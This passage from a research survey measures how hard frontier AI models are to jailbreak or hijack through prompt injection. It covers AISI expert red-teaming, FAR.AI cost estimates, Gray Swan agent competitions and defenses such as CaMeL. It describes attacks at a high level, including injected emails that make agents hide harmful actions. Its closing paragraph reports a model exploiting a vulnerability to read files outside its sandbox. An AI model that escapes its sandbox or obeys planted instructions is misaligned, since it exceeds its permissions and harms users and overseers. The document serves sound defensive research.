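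Designers also have more trouble finding their own mistakes when they defend language models than when they defend image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers reliably find the worst case, so a designer can run one and trust the result. With language models, people still often find attacks that automated methods miss, as the contest confirmed. Many researchers also use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defense that used the same model as its filter would score perfectly, because it would block every answer that model labels harmful.

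This uncertainty can make attacks look either stronger or weaker than they are. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which overstates how well attacks work. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model learn to exploit the scoring instead of the defense, and they checked every reported success by hand. Developers also change commercial models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

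Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little progress. They also report a more hopeful view that jailbreaks may be simpler to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Zhan and colleagues point out that prompt injection has a clearer test than jailbreaking, because researchers can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

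### Training attacker and defender together

Nasr and colleagues broke defenses that had trained models on attacks prepared in advance. In image classifiers, lasting gains came from training the model on new attacks generated against it as it learned. Two projects in 2026 applied this idea to language models by training an attacking model alongside the defender.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving an attacker and a small open-weight defender, then tested the defender on attacks from outside collections. On WildGuardTest, the attack success rate per prompt fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks that had circulated among users, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect this drop was smaller because the attacker had come to rely on a narrow set of tricks, which left the defender unprepared for others.

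A larger attacker produced a stronger defender. The defender's general knowledge was almost unchanged, but it answered 89% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 99%. The outside attack collections are static, so the results show that the defender can resist some unfamiliar attacks but don't show whether it can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

OpenAI tried the same approach on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main GPT-5 models. An attacker trained against a single defender kept repeating a few tricks, much as Microsoft's had. Training against many defenders made the attacks more varied. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6,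 then the company's newest model.

GPT-5.6 became better at resisting attacks it had not seen in training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all software-development tasks out of the training. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 contest.

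Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded when it could query the model repeatedly and adapt. The model was tested without the other safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. That rate is very low compared with earlier models, but an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 50 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since some targets are much harder than others.

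These are the best laboratory results so far for the defender, and they suggest that training can stop whole families of attacks, as Majumdar and Chavan's model requires. However, the attacker in the adaptive test was the same one that had supplied the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 had already trained against similar attacks. The people in the 2025 contest wrote their attacks for older models. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". A harder test would measure how long skilled outsiders who know how OpenAI trained the model take to break it.

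## The time and money needed to break deployed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts who attack AI systems with the developers' cooperation and record how long each attack takes. They attack whole products, including the filters and monitors around a model, so their tests are closer to what a real attacker would face than tests of a single research defense. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, because someone planning a weapon or a cyberattack usually needs many answers.

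### Hours of expert work

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The time they needed varied greatly between systems.

In one comparison, researchers attacked two leading models released six months apart, trying to get help with misusing biology, one of the most heavily guarded subjects. Breaking the first model took about 10 minutes, while breaking the second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

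The two times cover different kinds of work. For the earlier model, the expert only had to find and apply a public jailbreak, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. The expert had to invent a new jailbreak for the later model. AISI didn't name either model, and they may come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one product improved.

AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

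*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work, reports differences almost as large within a single model. AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model is very hard to jailbreak while users are posting harmful answers from it on less guarded subjects.

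AISI gives two reasons for the differences between subjects. Some monitors detect only one kind of misuse, leaving only the model's own training to prevent the others. Developers can also block a subject more easily when it has few harmless uses, because they turn away fewer legitimate users.

AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says that more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but that the large gains came from developers' investment in safeguards. If so, the time needed for a jailbreak depends largely on how much each developer spends on safeguards.

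### Help with cyberattacks in 2026

Misuse is harder to block in cybersecurity than in biology because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. For example, OpenAI lets ordinary users get help finding flaws in code but tries to stop users it hasn't vetted from running large automated searches for them.

In the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because OpenAI had set up the test copy incorrectly.

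AISI tested the next model over several rounds and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in each one, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked in long tasks such as developing exploits and didn't seem to make the model less competent. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before the release in July 2026, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones.

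Unlike a criminal, the AISI experts could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they could immediately see how the filters had labeled each attempt. The GPT-5.6 result is therefore strong evidence that universal jailbreaks exist, but a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need to find one. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 was easier or harder to break than GPT-5.5, because "within hours" is too vague to compare with six hours.

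OpenAI's own tests also suggest that cyber misuse is harder to catch than biological misuse. On sets of difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. It missed cyber cases almost four times as often, although the two sets may not be equally difficult.

The system card also gives a rare figure for a defender's effort. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at $1 an hour, that search would have cost more than $700,000, while six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $600. On these assumptions, OpenAI spent over a thousand times as much on one part of its defense as an expert's time would cost, and the experts still got past the model's safeguards.

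This is some of the best evidence for the cost claim, at least for cyber misuse and an attacker with inside information. The comparison is less favorable to ordinary attackers, who would have to find the skilled people, work without the inside information, and risk having OpenAI restrict or ban their accounts if their requests look suspicious. OpenAI's spending also protects the model against every attacker at once.

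OpenAI's search did produce a lasting fix for at least one attack. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks before OpenAI changed the safeguards, and on none afterward. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its competence. Some of the disguises tested on Claude Opus 4 made that model much less competent, but defenders evidently can't rely on every jailbreak to have that effect.

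In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts spend are no longer a full measure of the work in an attack.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

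Part of this gain may come from the choice of tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI designed the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adapted over several turns. These results are encouraging, but they are refusal rates for the model without its filters and can't be converted into hours of expert work.

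### How FAR.AI put a price on jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, began publishing dollar estimates of the cost of breaking deployed models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe their attacks on the leading models of four developers.

The researchers first collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and adapted each to work with any request. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Testing every combination would have cost far too much, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

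They then wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested each combination in up to three stages. It first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

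The average cost of a universal jailbreak is the amount spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, or about $3,650 in total. It found 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average of $278 each, or about $5,000 in total.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 combinations chosen by an expert |
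|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 |

When a search finds no combination that works, Timm and colleagues cannot divide by the number of successes, so they calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If three combinations in every 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. They can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 combinations on average, and the lower bound is the estimated cost of those attempts.

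The bound applies to the average attacker who uses this method. Even at a success rate of 0.3% per combination, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 combinations. Timm and colleagues give the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, so the bound can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

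Expertise made a larger difference than it appears from the table, because the expert chose only half as many combinations. With the expert, the success rate per combination rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. An attacker with this person's experience would probably break Grok on the first or second try. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, and Timm and colleagues suggest that tailoring them might have produced more jailbreaks. The failure against Claude and GPT is therefore weaker evidence of their strength than if the expert had designed the attacks for them.

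### What the dollar figures leave out

The $58 is an average over a search that found 63 jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests one combination at a time, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. This estimate accounts for many successful combinations being near-copies of one another.

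For cyber misuse, the estimated cost of breaking the model is $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24 for Grok in the same domain, using the simple average. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would spend $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. The models rank in the same order under every method, but the dollar amounts can change more than tenfold.

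The figures cover only the price of using the models, not the labor of building FAR.AI's tools, collecting the techniques and choosing combinations. A criminal without those tools would have to spend time or money to get them, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The researchers probably also undercounted jailbreaks and so overestimated their cost. When they checked their automatic grader against human judgments of 600 responses, it had missed about 24% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and usually fail the 75% test. The grader may do better on the clearest answers, and it did pass ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

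Jailbreaks missed by the grader are a less serious problem for the strongest models. When people read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks.

### Why AISI broke GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI did not

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found at least one in every round of testing, though the tests differed in several ways.

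| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Experts who could change their approach | A fixed list of 1,500 combinations of known techniques |
| Information | OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and live filter results | The model's replies |
| Domain | Cyber | Cyber and four kinds of weapon |
| Tasks | Included long tasks as an agent | Chat requests, some with a prepared follow-up |
| Version | Versions that OpenAI kept repairing | The model available in mid-July |
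| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | None |

The most important difference is probably that AISI's experts could learn from their failures. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they cost much more to run. Nasr and colleagues had already found that defenses that stop nearly every fixed attack often fail against adaptive ones, and the two results for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern.

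OpenAI may also have fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported before FAR.AI began testing. But those fixes probably don't explain the whole difference, since AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. The results for GPT-5.5 differ in the same way. AISI broke the model in six hours, but all 1,500 combinations FAR.AI tried failed.

The two findings are compatible. GPT-5.6 resisted a broad set of known techniques, which should stop most people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it did not resist skilled people who knew how its defenses worked.

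An attack on GPT-5.6 could therefore cost less than FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. Even if an expert charged $1,000 an hour, six hours of work would cost $6,000. But for an attacker who can't find such an expert, FAR.AI's figure may be the better guide.

### Success on single requests

A model can resist universal jailbreaks and still give many harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports how often automated attacks succeed on individual requests. The first round covered two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a second round some months later added Fable 5.1.

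Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. A model without safeguards wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
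| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording in response to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both kinds of rewording combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The rates for the two kinds of rewording are shares of the 7,826 requests, with one attempt or one search per request. The rate for the fixed disguises is a share of almost 47,000 attempts. The disguises almost always failed, which agrees with FAR.AI's finding that recent Claude models resist known techniques.

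FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while Franco obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. These results are consistent because an attack that works on 5% or 10% of requests is far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Most of Franco's categories are also outside the weapons domains that developers guard most carefully.

An attacker who wants one particular answer would probably fail with such an attack. But if any harmful answer will do, perhaps to embarrass the developer, 60 different requests would give about a 95% chance of at least one success at Fable 5's success rate of 5.02%, assuming the requests were typical and independent.

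Fable 5 resisted repeated rewording better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it more often gave no answer. It replied to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the attack succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies do protect against attackers, but a model that returns more of them may also leave more legitimate users without an answer, which the study didn't measure.

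Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to break with the attacks used on all three. But Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, so part of the difference may come from better attacks. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised every success rate by a similar amount, whereas the rate for a single persuasive rewording rose 18-fold and the rate for repeated rewording less than doubled.

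This argument is only moderately convincing. A better writer could help most with the single rewording, because an attacker with one try can't make up for a weak attempt with later ones. Franco acknowledges that testing Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the question, and that nobody has done it.

### The attacker's choice of model

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If every leading model could give them the help they want, they would need to pay only for the cheapest one to break. By FAR.AI's averages, that is Grok 4.5, at $58. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to jailbreak, these attackers would still pay $58. If xAI made Grok as hard to jailbreak as Claude, they would switch to Gemini and pay $278. The price would pass $14,000 only if Google improved its safeguards too.

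The low price of breaking Grok is weak evidence that attackers have an inherent advantage, because Anthropic and OpenAI stopped the same 1,500 combinations. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could reach this level with methods that are already public and in commercial use. At least some of these methods need little computing power, as the second version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers showed. But Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so catching up may take time.

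Which model is weakest also depends on the subject. FAR.AI's launch statement says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain, but the full results contain no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The random search found none in biology for any of the four models. An attacker limited to this method would therefore have gained nothing there by switching models, although the grader's errors make that result less certain.

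Switching to a weakly guarded model also has a drawback if that model is less capable. When only the best model can do a task, an attacker has to get past its safeguards or wait. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore allow time for other protections, even though weakly guarded or open-weight models will eventually catch up. How long this delay lasts depends on the slowest developers as well as the most careful one.

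### Comparing hours and dollars across years

The rise in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours is evidence against the trend claim, at least for biological misuse of some leading models up to 2025. But Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A change in attack time therefore reflects changes in both the safeguards and the attackers' methods.

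If better tools doubled the speed of AISI's experts during those six months, the later model would have taken them 14 hours with the old tools. The safeguards would therefore have become about 80 times harder to break, even though the time the experts needed rose only 40-fold. If a new model then takes six hours to jailbreak, the same as its predecessor, but better tools have again doubled the experts' speed, its safeguards are twice as strong, yet breaking them still takes six hours.

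The trend claim depends on how long attackers need with their current tools. To find out whether the developer's work made a difference, testers would also have to try the old tools on the new model. Neither AISI's published times nor Franco's study includes that comparison.

FAR.AI used the same attacks on two versions of Grok. With the expert's combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains it stayed about the same or rose. Averaging across domains would hide this difference.

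FAR.AI plans to update its list of attacks over time, which will keep the test relevant but make later prices hard to compare with those from 2026. It could also run the original list on new models to allow comparison, but developers may train their models to resist those attacks. Good results on the original list would then be weaker evidence each year of how well a model resists new attacks.

Dollar figures also change for reasons unrelated to security. If xAI halved the price of using Grok, the cost of finding a jailbreak would fall from $58 to $29 with the same safeguards. If Grok began to write longer answers, the cost would rise. The number of attempts is easier to compare across years, if testers also record their working hours, computing power, the information they had and failed attacks.

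For cyber misuse, there are too few results to show a trend. AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and "hours" to jailbreak GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI reported refusal rates instead of time. These results don't show that jailbreaks are getting easier, but they also don't show the large rise in difficulty that AISI measured in biology.

None of these measures includes the value of a successful jailbreak, which rises as models become more capable. OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If jailbreaking such a model took six hours, as it did for GPT-5.5, an attacker would gain much more for the same time. Developers therefore have to make each new model take more time or money to jailbreak just to keep the attacker's return from rising.

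## Attacks on agents in tests and in use

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent take actions, rather than just to get an answer, as with a jailbreak. An agent that reads email, pays invoices or edits code does so with its user's permissions, and the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it.

### Why no patch separates instructions from data

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A website builds a database query by combining its own commands with text a visitor types, such as a name. If the programmers are careless, a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately,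 so that the database never runs the text.

Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The developer can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore commands in marked text. This makes the model less likely to obey the hidden instruction, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it won't. A list of forbidden phrases helps even less, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

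David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the agent can, and not to use a language model where that risk is unacceptable. Two weeks later, OpenAI similarly forecast that injections are unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both claims are about whether any injections will still succeed, not how many.

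In Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, which The Decoder contrasted with OpenAI's statement, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. That looks more hopeful, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so OpenAI's forecast could still be right.

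### Two public competitions

The largest collections of attempted attacks come from a series of public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first large competition on agents, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers its successor.

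| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first competition, participants broke every model on every behavior they targeted. However, many of these attacks weren't prompt injections in the sense used here, because participants could also play the user. In one scenario, a user persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table, presumably because one session can include many attempts.

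Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per behavior, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviors. With ten, most models broke them on close to 100%. Attackers only had to swap a new task into one template, which worked on 58% of behaviors for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As with jailbreaks, one person's discovery can make attacks easier for many others.

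The second competition had stricter rules. Participants could plant text in only one place, such as an email, a code file or a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hide it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary.

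Under these rules, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the models took the harmful action. Gemini took it in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other conditions in about half of those. Opus 4.5's reply met them in about a quarter of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts.

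Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern, and models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

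This matters for the attacker in Lohn's model who practices in private on an open-weight model, where no defender can see the failed attempts. Such practice would have prepared the attacker well for other weak models but would have been nearly useless against the strongest. An attacker who practiced on the strongest model would develop attacks that work on many models, but that model's developer could see the failed attempts.

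During the second competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that working attacks were running out. But nobody was repairing the models in those weeks, and participants could reuse attacks that worked, so this is weak evidence about whether repairs would have slowed the attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to find out which tools the agent has. But the participants weren't the most skilled attackers possible. OpenAI later used its own copy of the competition's scenarios to test GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

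### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though people often use this calculation to argue that a low success rate gives little protection.

VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts, but the success rate was only 78.6% even after 200. Evidently, some scenarios were easy to break and others withstood all 200 attempts.

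The competition results for Opus 4.5 show the same thing. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

An average success rate of 1% can therefore describe very different situations. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against one agent in ten and none succeed against the other nine. After 100 attempts on each, an attacker has hijacked about 10% of the agents, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. Learning raises the share hijacked, because an attacker who improves after each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

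An attacker who sends one email to 1,000 agents, with an average success rate of 1%, can expect 10 victims. If the agents respond independently, the number will nearly always be close to 10. If they all run the same model and respond in the same way, the email might have a 99% chance of fooling none of them and a 1% chance of fooling all 1,000. The expected number is still 10, but a long period without incidents could be followed by a very large one.

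### Rates in developers' own tests

Developers now publish how often injection attacks succeed against new models. Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks from its 2026 competitions, allows a rough comparison between companies. The table gives the average chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts per scenario. The figures come from the September 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

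| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, so small differences between their models mean little. The benchmark also changes, and a good score on older attacks can apparently go out of date within months. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts when Anthropic released it, compared with 4.8% in the September table. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun testing with its filters switched on.

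Anthropic also used Shade, an attacking model from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell in the next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Probes" are monitors that check the material an agent reads for planted instructions. All the models used extended reasoning.

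| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7%, 31 of 40 | 86.9%, 40 of 40 | 34.1%, 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to 9% when only the attacker changed. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths but did not fully protect any scenario, so they help mainly when failed attempts risk exposing the attacker.

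These rates are too high to use as forecasts. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, and Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know their target that well and risk being caught each time they try. Still, the test shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker's skill.

A safeguard against misuse by the user also had the unexpected side effect of making the Fable 5.1 agent easier for outsiders to hijack. When Anthropic's filters flag a possible request for help with hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filters passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack.

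Agents that work through a screen or browser resisted attacks much better. Shade made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 2 of the 2,800 succeeded. In 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. But the browser attacks were written for an older model and reused, so the zero is weak evidence of how well those safeguards would stop an attacker who adapts.

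OpenAI's figures also depend on who attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in an average of 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models, and notes that these rates aren't probabilities of a breach in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.21% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries against Astra for an even chance of success, compared with about 18 against Sol.

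That is an 18-fold improvement against attacks from OpenAI's own automated system, which it also used to train Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell by only about two-thirds. The outside benchmark is probably the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers.

Another OpenAI test exposed agents to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, which helps explain why Sol failed much more often than in the other tests.

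All these tests use simulated tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more realistic test: a three-week public bounty for injections against agent products as companies deploy them. If the organizers published the failed attempts and the hours participants spent, the results would come much closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

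A developer can also accept that some injections will work and limit their effects. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). David C cites the paper as one of the first major publications on this approach.

Suppose a user tells the agent to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it. A second model reads the notes to extract the address and name, but it can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

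The planted text could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To guard against this, ordinary software outside both models runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks these records against a set of rules. If the rules don't allow the document to go to that address, it blocks the email or asks the user. This check works the same way however persuasive the planted text is.

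The defense made the agent moderately less useful. The agent completed 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues also used, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The filter PIGuard had nearly halved task completion and still let most adaptive attacks through.

CaMeL doesn't stop planted text from making the second model write a false summary, which reaches the user because it breaks no rule about actions. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a user who sees too many warnings may start approving everything. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. It works poorly for a request like "do whatever my boss's email asks," because the agent can't plan the work without reading the email and taking instructions from it.

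A simpler approach is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. David C recommends a version in which an agent that reads material from an outsider keeps only the privileges that outsider would have. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't open private files, so the stranger couldn't steal them through the agent, but the agent also couldn't use them to answer a customer's honest question. OpenAI similarly advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows, and to avoid broad requests such as asking it to review their emails and take any action needed.

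A sandbox limits damage by running the agent in a closed-off part of a computer. But a sandbox is software and can have vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, exploit such a vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, and no injection was involved, but a hijacked agent with the same skills might do the same for an attacker.

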